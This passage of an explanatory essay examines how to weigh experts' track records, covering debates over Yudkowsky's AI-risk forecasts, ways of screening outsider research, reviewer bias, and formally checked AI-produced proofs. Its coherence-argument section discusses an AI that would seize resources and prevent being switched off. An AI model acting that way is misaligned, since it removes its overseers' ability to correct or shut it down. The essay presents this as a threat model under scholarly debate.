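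The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small programming team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build an AI that could rewrite its own code. The AI would then improve so quickly that it could soon take over the world. Hanson thought that progress would depend more on computing power and on what he called content, roughly the knowledge a system contains.

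Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that a fairly small change in the brain's design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel accepts that the code for a human-level mind could be short, perhaps about ten million lines, but says that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power to learn anything useful.

Garfinkel is less fair about how large a jump Yudkowsky predicted. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But Hanson had proposed that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and rightly argues that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction. Still, a reader who skipped the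 footnote would think worse of Yudkowsky than the debate supports.

Garfinkel's fourth charge is that Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s. The arguments relied heavily on a sudden takeoff, a very fast jump from modest to overwhelmingly powerful AI, and many researchers later found this premise less convincing. Garfinkel's revised charge is narrower and easier to defend: nobody in the early or middle 2000s should have been very confident of a sudden takeoff, because its proponents had not yet answered many of the possible arguments for a slow one.

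### Coherence arguments

Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had overrated coherence arguments, which start from the costs of inconsistent choices. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the fruit they started with and are three pence poorer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles. If someone's preferences never go round in a circle and meet a few other conditions, that person acts as if they gave each outcome *x* a number *u(x)*, called its utility, and chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

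$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,u(x)$$

A 2016 introduction to AI risk by Yudkowsky began with an argument of this kind. A very capable AI would not waste resources through inconsistent choices, so people should expect it to act as if it were maximising expected utility. Whatever it aimed to achieve in the world, it could usually achieve more by gaining resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. It would therefore tend to conflict with people.

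Shah objected that the theorem allows any utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch, for example, maximises a utility function that gives a score of one to histories of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches, and zero to all others. The robot is perfectly consistent but has no use for money or power. Showing that an AI would be dangerous therefore requires a further premise about what it will want. A defender can supply one, since companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that bring about results in the world. But the theorem then adds little, because most of the support for the conclusion comes from this premise.

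Garfinkel later thought of dropping this example, after comments by Shah and another reader showed him a more favourable interpretation of what Yudkowsky meant, although he was not sure it was correct. Before publishing the post, he had estimated about a 50 per cent chance that he would eventually want to correct something in it.

### How much the list proves

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* asked why he had not chosen them more fairly. Garfinkel thought a one-sided list was acceptable because Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes.

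Garfinkel later explained that, some years before making the list, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. They gave him the impression that a dramatic, overconfident prediction guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. For the list, he picked the examples that came to mind first. When he realised he couldn't show that these were the main predictions of each stage, he dropped that claim and added warnings. A list of the main predictions would have been much better evidence. He also conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how far to defer, and that he could have presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

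The newsletter Future Matters broadly agreed with Garfinkel and suspected that a systematic review would support him, but found some of the objections to his method plausible. Such a review would have trouble with recent predictions because, as a commenter who defended the old examples pointed out under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, it takes years to find out whether a technology forecast or an argument about risk holds up.

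Garfinkel's last criticism was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel says his account of those years mostly explains why he took so long to worry about AI, not why his forecasts failed. Yudkowsky has conceded some points about technology. In a conversation with Ngo in late 2021, he granted that the abilities of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, were "some evidence" for a rival view of AI progress.

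### Ngo's defence of Yudkowsky

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but strongly rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. He wrote that Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He argued that most people without such a record have never made a big claim, largely because they did not have the early insights. Ngo recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still following the general direction of his views more than almost anyone else's.

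Counting errors favours people who make few predictions and people who repeat the average opinion. Ngo distinguishes between the probability that a person's own reasoning supports and the probability they would give after taking everyone else's opinion into account. Yudkowsky usually seems to state the first, while more cautious people state the second, which makes him look worse calibrated even if his own reasoning is just as good. If readers defer only to the more cautious people, everyone ends up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

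Garfinkel answered that the originator of an idea is not necessarily the best judge of it. For example, the first person to take the Covid-19 lab-leak theory seriously is not now the most reliable person to ask whether it is true. Originators have had the most time to think about their theory, which is a reason to listen to them, but they may be attached to it. They may also have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it. Someone who was dismissive at first but later changed their mind, as Holden Karnofsky did about AI, has at least shown some openness to evidence.

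Ngo and Garfinkel largely agree about originality. Another commenter called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from roughly 2004 to 2014, but still advised readers to take from him "we're probably doomed" rather than a 99 per cent chance of doom. The remaining dispute is whether the exact probability matters.

### What a wrong probability costs

Shah thought that frequent error matters little to a researcher looking for ideas but a great deal to somebody who has to make decisions now, such as whether to fund an organisation that would help Yudkowsky do more work. Ngo replied with a calculation, assuming that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. If Yudkowsky thinks this 90 per cent likely and Ngo thinks it 10 per cent likely, a funder who adopted Yudkowsky's figure would value the organisation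 nine times as highly as one who adopted Ngo's.

But Ngo did not propose adopting Yudkowsky's figure. He would halve it to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30 per cent of the weight, and give the other 70 per cent to the rest of the field, which for simplicity he supposed to agree with him:

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

A funder who gave Yudkowsky no special weight would use a figure of about 0.1. The two funders' figures would therefore differ only by a factor of about two, which Ngo considered small compared with the other uncertainties in such a grant.

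Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. He compared it with choosing between treating children for intestinal worms and giving cash to poor families. If one person thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the supporters of deworming are right and another thinks 50 per cent, Ngo's method would make deworming worth only 1.4 times as much to the first person as to the second. The method leaves out how much good deworming does if its supporters are right, and how much good the same money would do as cash.

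Shah's own examples gave differences of several orders of magnitude. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone does no lasting good if AI will kill everyone anyway. At a 99.99 per cent chance of doom from AI, the prevention matters in only one future in 10,000, whereas at Shah's figure of under 50 per cent it matters in more than half. The 99.99 per cent figure was second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95 per cent. Ngo thought the higher numbers came from assuming that Yudkowsky's claims were never too pessimistic.

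Whether Shah or Ngo is right depends on whether a funder adopts Yudkowsky's number or only gives it some weight. Suppose Yudkowsky's estimate is 95 per cent and everyone else's is 5 per cent. A funder who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate should value the prevention of such pandemics at only one-nineteenth of what the others do. But a funder who gives him 20 per cent of the weight should put the chance of surviving AI at

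$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.77$$

This funder should value the work only about a fifth less than someone who ignores Yudkowsky would, so Ngo is right that partial deference changes little in this case.

It can change much more when Yudkowsky's view makes a project look better. If his view implies that a project is worth 1,000 times what the others think, a funder who gives him 20 per cent of the weight should value it at about 200 times their figure. Lowering his weight from 20 to 10 per cent would only halve that value, but lowering his weight to zero would reduce the value about 200-fold. Whether the funder gives him any weight can therefore matter far more than the exact weight.

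Ngo sees this as a reason not to average different people's estimates, since one view with enormous numbers can determine every decision. Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, adds that averaging can produce advice nobody would endorse. In his example, one adviser thinks a student will probably get into a famous university but regret going, and another thinks the student will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. If the first adviser puts the chances of getting in and of being happy there at 90 and 10 per cent, and the second puts them at 10 and 90, both see a 9 per cent chance that the student will get in and be happy. Averaging their answers to each question gives 50 per cent for both, and so a 25 per cent chance of getting in and being happy.

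Ngo would instead ask what actions follow from each view and give each a share of the money or time, or control over the decisions that matter most under that view. Overconfidence does less harm under this rule because someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of dangerous nanotechnology within a decade and someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent will probably both recommend working on its safety.

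Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but noted that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting a person's share from 50 to 30 per cent moves a fifth of all resources, and a record like Yudkowsky's is relevant to that choice. Ideally, the shares would depend on how well each person's past advice would have worked. Shah rated that test 7 out of 10 for relevance but only 1 for ease of use, and rated examining people's stated beliefs 3 for relevance and 5 for ease of use. A commenter on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* thought Ngo was wrong to treat each view as self-contained. Most views give strong predictions about only a few things, so two views seldom conflict directly, and a reader can often use each one where its predictions are strong.

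### The predictions in 2026

Several of the disputed predictions are now easier to judge. The table includes some of Hanson's and one on which Yudkowsky disagreed with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries but considers him far too confident.

| Prediction | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology that could destroy the world by 2010 | Wrong |
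| Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI surpasses people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: a small team with little computing power builds the decisive AI | Looks wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: an AI that can improve itself soon leaves everyone else behind | Unresolved |
| Hanson, 2008: computing power and content matter more than Yudkowsky thinks | Right so far |
| Hanson, 2008: praise for Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts | Cyc looks like a dead end |
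| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least a 16 per cent chance that AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 (Christiano: 8 per cent) | It happened in July 2025 |

Yudkowsky's clearest error in the 2008 debate was to underestimate how much computing power AI would need. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and the best systems learn from vast amounts of text and other data. He did better at predicting how simple and general the methods would be. Much the same kind of program now handles language, pictures and mathematics, whereas Hanson expected more from the slow accumulation of many specialised tools. The Olympiad result is a small but real success for Yudkowsky, favouring him over Christiano by a factor of about two.

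Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff is harder to judge. He expected AI to have little effect on the world until one project leapt ahead. Instead, it first became a large industry, with several companies competing closely for the lead. But his prediction was mainly about what happens once an AI can do the work of improving itself. Some developers say their systems already write most of their code, so part of that process may have begun. So far it has produced nothing like the jump in economic output that he and Hanson discussed, but it could still speed up.

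Yudkowsky's largest success is that many experts now share his basic worry. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. In a survey that year of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

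Ngo counted the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views as better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. That shift is weak evidence that the views are true, because Yudkowsky helped persuade the movement's members, and it attracted people who already found his arguments convincing. Agreement from researchers such as Hinton and Bengio is better evidence, since they built their careers outside the movement and had no stake in his being right. But they agree with him only that the danger is serious, not that disaster is nearly certain. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked directly for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, their median answer was 5 per cent, much closer to Garfinkel's estimate than to Yudkowsky's.

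## How mathematicians and scientists screen work by outsiders

Reading an original but unreliable thinker is worthwhile only if the ideas are quick to check, and in mathematics they seldom are, since a long proof can take weeks to check. Anyone known for work on a famous problem regularly receives claimed solutions from strangers, nearly all of them wrong, and has to choose which ones to read.

Ignoring an outsider can also be a serious mistake. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Two other Cambridge mathematicians had reportedly returned similar letters without comment. Hardy recognised some of the formulas and proved others with effort. He could not prove a few, but he thought nobody could have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He brought Ramanujan to Cambridge,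 although some of the claims about prime numbers turned out to be wrong.

### Aaronson's ten signs

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He admitted that the author's name affects the decision in practice, but limited his list to what a reader can tell from the text. The reasons in the table come partly from his list.

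| Sign | Why it is informative |
|---|---|
| The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting software | Mathematicians learn it as students, so authors who don't use it have probably had little contact with them |
| They misunderstand the question | A correct answer to another question doesn't solve this one |
| The method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false | A valid method can't prove a falsehood |
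| The result conflicts with a known impossibility proof that the authors never mention | One of the two proofs is wrong, and other people have checked the older one |
| "We show" has become "seems to work" by the end | The authors don't have a proof |
| The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea | If routine methods were enough, somebody would probably have solved the problem already |
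| It doesn't build on earlier work | Even the best mathematicians rely on other people's results |
| It spends pages on standard material | Anyone able to solve the problem would know that readers don't need this |
| It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | Experts already know why a famous problem matters |
| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Many people have probably tried them |

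Aaronson says the TeX test alone catches at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs. Suppose it catches 60 per cent, that 2 per cent of correct breakthroughs also fail it, and that one claim in 1,000 is correct. A claim that fails then has about one chance in 30,000 of being correct, and a claim that passes still has only about one in 400. Failing is much stronger evidence than passing, which is typical of quick tests. The physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover both wrote breakthrough papers without TeX, so the test does sometimes reject correct work.

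The third and fourth signs are different because they can refute a proof outright. The 3SAT problem is to set variables to true or false so that they satisfy many conditions, each involving three variables. Most experts think no fast method for this exists. A fast method is known for 2SAT, the version in which each condition involves only two variables. An argument that 3SAT has no fast method must therefore be wrong if it would work equally well for 2SAT. A commenter on Aaronson's list recalled an author who noticed this contradiction in his proof but didn't see that it ruined the proof. When faced with the objection, he replied that his lemma was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm.

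The last sign is the hardest to apply, though Aaronson says it often decides the matter. In 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur used fairly elementary techniques to find a fast, certain test for whether a number is prime. One commenter thought their paper failed three of the ten tests. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw in it a big new idea and a reason nobody had tried that idea before. He also says that a paper can fail some of the tests and still be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

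### Baez's Crackpot Index

*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the physicist John Baez, is a half-joking points system for rating would-be revolutions in physics. Authors start at minus 5. Each statement widely agreed to be false adds 1 point, and each logical inconsistency adds 3. Announcing how long one has worked on the theory adds 10, comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40, and presenting a revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions adds 50.

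A paper with 20 false statements therefore scores 15, and one that has no errors but compares its author to Galileo scores 35. The philosopher Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased that outright inconsistency adds so few points. The weights make sense if the score measures the author and not the theory. Competent physicists make false statements fairly often but very rarely allege a conspiracy to suppress their work, so the allegation is much stronger evidence that an author is a crackpot.

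Baez adds 5 points for each false, empty or inconsistent statement that an author keeps making despite careful correction. Working scientists seem to agree that this is a bad sign. A writer for Times Higher Education recalls in *Who are you calling a pseudoscientist?* asking scientists at social events to describe a pseudoscientist. The most common answer, heard at least a dozen times, was a colleague who had published a crazy result and refused to correct it. By contrast, Aaronson's *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* recalls an earlier post in which he admitted four substantive errors in his published work.

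However, an unfairly ignored researcher may also complain about the establishment, and so score badly for a correct complaint. Baez adds 20 points for emailing him to complain that the index suppresses original thinkers. Caldwell's *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, which adapts the index for claims about prime numbers, subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. This deduction protects established mathematicians who sound eccentric, but it would have done little for Ramanujan in 1913.

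### Moderation on arXiv

arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. In 2015 the sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, interviewed five of its volunteer moderators, and he also drew on interviews with its founder, Paul Ginsparg. Fewer than six full-time staff were then handling about 100,000 submissions a year.

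arXiv's moderators ask whether a competent journal editor would send a paper to referees, not whether the paper is right, and they accept it if in doubt. They mostly go by familiar names, titles, methods and references, and read very few papers in full. One moderator thought he had rejected three to five papers in ten years. Between July 2014 and June 2015, arXiv rejected just under 1 per cent of physics submissions.

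Software does much of the sorting first. One program uses technical words such as "superconductivity" to find the right category for a paper. Papers it couldn't place were often the work of cranks, which surprised Ginsparg because he had designed it to recognise subjects, not quality. A second program looks only at the most common words, which people trained in a field use in characteristic proportions that outsiders don't match. Together the programs sometimes caught papers that moderators had missed, and Ginsparg called the result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

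Both programs measure whether an author writes like an insider. They learn partly from moderators' past decisions, and moderators see the subject program's output when making new ones. If moderators are biased against a topic, the software may learn that bias.

If no specialist community would want a paper, arXiv's moderators can move it to "general physics", which many physicists regard as a dump for crackpots. Reyes-Galindo tells the story of a physicist he calls Sisyphus, who had held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities and spent some 35 years applying unusual mathematics to physics. arXiv rejected one of his papers. He says the referee objected that he had been writing such papers for decades and there was no reason to keep posting them. When he later got a paper into conference proceedings, arXiv listed it under general physics. This is only his side of the story,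 and the rejected paper may have been bad, but the reason he reports was his history, not a mistake in the paper.

### Fringe physics as a way of working

In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, the sociologists Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) looked for a better way to tell fringe physics from the mainstream. They say that nearly all the papers arXiv rejects look like ordinary scientific papers. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three conferences. At one, at least nine of the 23 listed speakers had doctorates in physics or a related subject, so a doctorate doesn't separate fringe physicists from mainstream ones either.

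Physicists who study gravitational waves told Harry Collins why they ignored a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was wrong, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and attacks on relativity were long out of date. None of these reasons identifies a mistake in the argument. Machine learning researchers could have said similar things about early writing on AI risk, much of which appeared on blogs.

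Collins and two fellow sociologists compare how groups do science. In mainstream science, they see a constant tension between individual originality and respect for what others have established. Many fringe groups keep only the originality, which they call "pathological individualism". The Natural Philosophy Alliance, for example, announced that it accepts no authorities except logic and empirical data. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could rely on anyone else's measurements. Its members agreed that modern physics was wrong, but each had a different replacement, such as an expanding Earth or an electric universe.

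Another warning sign is a group that exists mainly to oppose an accepted theory. Collins and colleagues advise policymakers to take the views of such groups less seriously. They treat university parapsychology separately, because its experiments and journals resemble those of any other science. The difference is that parapsychologists have made their claims for so long without a breakthrough that scientists have stopped paying attention.

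These criteria are useful to a funder who can't follow the physics, and they are harder to fake than a paper's appearance. But they describe communities, and a member of a bad community can still be right. They also work poorly on borderline cases. For long periods, physicists didn't think it respectable to ask what quantum theory means, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. The historian David Kaiser has argued that work from this neglected area later helped quantum computing and cryptography.

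### What a novice can use

Most of these signs are useless to a juror or a minister, who can't tell whether a technique is too weak or a citation is missing. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give in support of their own views and against each other's
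2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. what other people who can judge expertise think of them, including through degrees and appointments
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices often can't judge an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman thought this was some evidence in favor of the first expert, though that expert may just be a quicker or smoother debater. He was also cautious about treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a guru's hundred followers would agree with whatever he said, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of one and adds no evidence beyond his opinion.

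Goldman thought track records were especially useful because a technical claim can later become one that anyone can check. A novice who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still go outside on the day and see whether it happens.

C. Thi Nguyen, in "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2020), points out that this works only in some fields. Anyone can see that a bridge has fallen or that an engine runs. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no such public test and recognising skill takes the same skill as exercising it. He thinks ethics and the appreciation of art may be cognitive islands. Someone with poor moral judgement will tend to choose advisers whose moral judgement is also poor, and their advice will make that person's judgement worse. Sincere effort doesn't solve the problem, because people use the same faulty judgement to check their choices.

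In pure mathematics, only mathematicians can tell whether a proof of an abstract theorem works, and most of them can do so only in their own area. Outsiders have trusted them both because mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing and because so much engineering relies on their results. Forecasts of an unprecedented disaster are also hard for a novice to test, since the event that would settle the question would come too late.

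Laypeople don't always give much weight to credentials. In *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026) showed German adults the same text about preparing for natural disasters. Some read that its author had a long academic career in the subject, and others that the author had only a personal interest after a local flood. In the first study, 203 people rated the text's credibility at 4.85 out of 7 when it came from the academic and 4.47 when it came from the amateur. A second study, with 182 people, found no reliable difference, even though participants clearly recognised who the expert was. Perhaps the text deserved lower ratings whoever wrote it, because it claimed that nature-based measures alone could prevent natural disasters.

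### Wegener's wrong mechanism

People who think experts reject outsiders too readily often cite Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents have matching rocks, fossils of the same small reptile and traces of the same ancient ice sheets. Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, although continental rock seemed too light to sink into the ocean floor.

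Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed the continents towards the equator and that the pull of the Moon and the Sun dragged them westwards. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both forces were far too small. A tidal force strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within about a year. Jeffreys also objected that continents couldn't plough through the stronger rock of the ocean floor. Wegener further weakened his case by relying on faulty measurements, which showed Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year instead of a couple of centimetres.

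Geologists were right to reject this mechanism, but many rejected drift along with it. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the lack of a sound mechanism can't have been the whole reason, because geologists had accepted the ice ages before anyone could explain them. American geologists in particular disliked how Wegener reasoned. They thought good scientists collected observations and weighed several explanations, whereas he seemed to have started with a theory and looked for support.

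Around 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the continents could carry them, but he persuaded few people. Opinion changed in the 1960s, largely because magnetic surveys showed that new ocean floor forms at ridges and spreads outwards. Continents and ocean floor ride on the same moving plates, so the continents don't plough through the floor. Wegener had correctly argued that continents move, but his explanation of what moves them was wrong.

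However, Wegener did get past the screening. Publishers translated his book into several languages, and petroleum geologists held a symposium on it in New York in 1926. Experts read his work but rejected it too confidently, so his case gives them little reason to read more unsolicited letters. It better shows why they should keep the evidence when a theory fails, since the matching rocks and fossils still needed an explanation after Jeffreys criticized the theory.

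Gradowski, a philosopher of science, describes a paradox in which scientists must discount fringe theories to protect established knowledge but also value them as a source of new ideas. Wegener's success doesn't show how often fringe theories turn out to be right. When Bartlett did his fieldwork, 81 people in a database of dissident scientists listed the expanding Earth among their interests. Geologists have had good reason to ignore that theory for decades.

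### Reviewers who disliked the results

Experts can also misjudge work that they do read. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal to assess a manuscript on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it. Behaviourists generally expected that it wouldn't. All versions of the manuscript described the same procedure, but some reported results supporting the behaviourist view, some reported the opposite, and others had mixed results or none.

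On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods at 4.2 on average when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome. They rated whether the paper deserved publication at 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. The manuscript also contained a real, accidental mistake, which 71 per cent of reviewers noticed when the results were unwelcome, compared with 25 per cent when they were welcome. The groups were small, at about 15 reviewers each, and reviewers of the same version often disagreed. Still, an author looking for mistakes in a paper could benefit from showing it to someone who dislikes the conclusion.

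Unlike Mahoney, Jonathan Koehler controlled what his reviewers believed. In 1993 he gave 297 graduate students in the sciences background information about invented topics, which made a hypothesis look likely or unlikely to varying degrees. The students then judged two research reports, and rated a report higher if it agreed with the belief Koehler had given them. The effect was larger when the belief was stronger. In a second study, parapsychologists and sceptics judged reports on extrasensory perception and also favoured the ones that agreed with their own views.

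This is belief bias among trained readers, though Koehler acknowledged that some suspicion of surprising results is reasonable. He also found a larger effect on general verdicts, such as the overall quality of the methods, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. So an editor can ask reviewers to name the faulty step instead of asking whether the work seems good.

The author's name can affect reviewers just as much. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the little-known researcher's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw only the laureate's.

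### Polished prose after 2022

Michael Brown, a scientist at Monash University, has called sloppy manuscripts and poor grammar warning signs, because people who spend months on careful research usually write carefully too. But polished writing helps distinguish good researchers from bad ones only if good researchers can produce it more easily, and anyone can now use a language model to fix the grammar, typeset the paper in TeX and add a review of earlier work.

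*Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, gives the best evidence of the change. Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues analysed about 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv and two similar sites between 2018 and mid-2024. They used wording to estimate when each author had started writing with a language model. Authors who started then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and more than 50% more on the other two sites, than similar authors who didn't.

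Before language models were in use, papers in more complex language were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers that seemed to involve a language model, the opposite was true, so a busy reader who took complex language as a quick sign of quality would have favoured papers that were less likely to be published. The method for detecting language model use probably misses authors who edit the output carefully, so the reversal may apply mainly to papers with obviously machine-written text.

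Job applications have changed in a similar way. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a freelancing website where employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, until language models could do the tailoring. In a simulation where written applications carried no information, the most able fifth of workers got 19 per cent fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14 per cent more.

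arXiv has responded by relying less on the text. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating a university email address as enough to let a newcomer post. First-time authors now generally need an established author in the field to vouch for them. These rules are hard to satisfy with a language model, but they are also hard on honest outsiders, who used to be able to prove themselves on the page and may not know anyone who could vouch for them.

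### Proofs that a computer can check

Aaronson's list includes the objection that nobody would need such signs if authors wrote their proofs in a form that computers could check. He treated this as unrealistic in 2008, but it is now practical for many results. In Lean, the best-known system, an author writes each definition and step in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the proof comes from a Fields medallist, a crank or an AI system.

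Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement typed into it. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 minus 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this can correctly prove a statement that doesn't mean what they intended. A reader must still check that the definitions and the final statement match the original problem, and that the author hasn't added a convenient assumption. This usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires an expert.

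On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model, a large-scale test of these ideas. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

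Many of the manuscripts would have failed an ordinary screening. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of them AI rubbish and told reporters that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have binned it as a journal editor. The quality was uneven, though, and Hector Pasten thought that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

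OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about results without Lean proofs.

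Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. These failures do not affect whether a result with a sound Lean proof is true, but they help readers judge how likely the other results are to be wrong. Suppose the model solved 300 of its 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2 per cent of the others. It would then have 374 apparent solutions, of which 74, or about one in five, would be wrong, far more than a reader would expect from knowing only that the model rarely produced such proofs.

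Mathematicians kept reading partly because of the Lean proofs and partly because of who had sent the papers. OpenAI's record justified paying attention to its claims but not accepting them without checking. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how OpenAI researchers announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a well-known list. In fact, the model had found existing solutions that the list's owner had missed. By September 2026, however, OpenAI had published a proof, with a Lean version, for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

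That proof also shows how a formal check can mislead. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

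OpenAI brought in outside experts for three further results announced in late October. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm for 3SAT can be much faster than exponential. Most specialists believed the hypothesis, but it was never proved, so the claim doesn't conflict with any known impossibility proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the text and a Lean version at their request.

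OpenAI has a 1,147-page claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check the argument and can judge the claim only by how much they trust OpenAI and the committee.

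## Judging an organisation by its arguments

Mathematicians who wait for OpenAI's committee have to trust an organisation instead of a single author, and an organisation's mistakes are harder to interpret. The engineers who left three sound dams out of their report might work for a firm of fifty people. The council can infer little about the firm's next report if one employee compiled the table and has since left, but it can infer a good deal if nobody at the firm ever checks a table.

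### When one member's error counts against the whole

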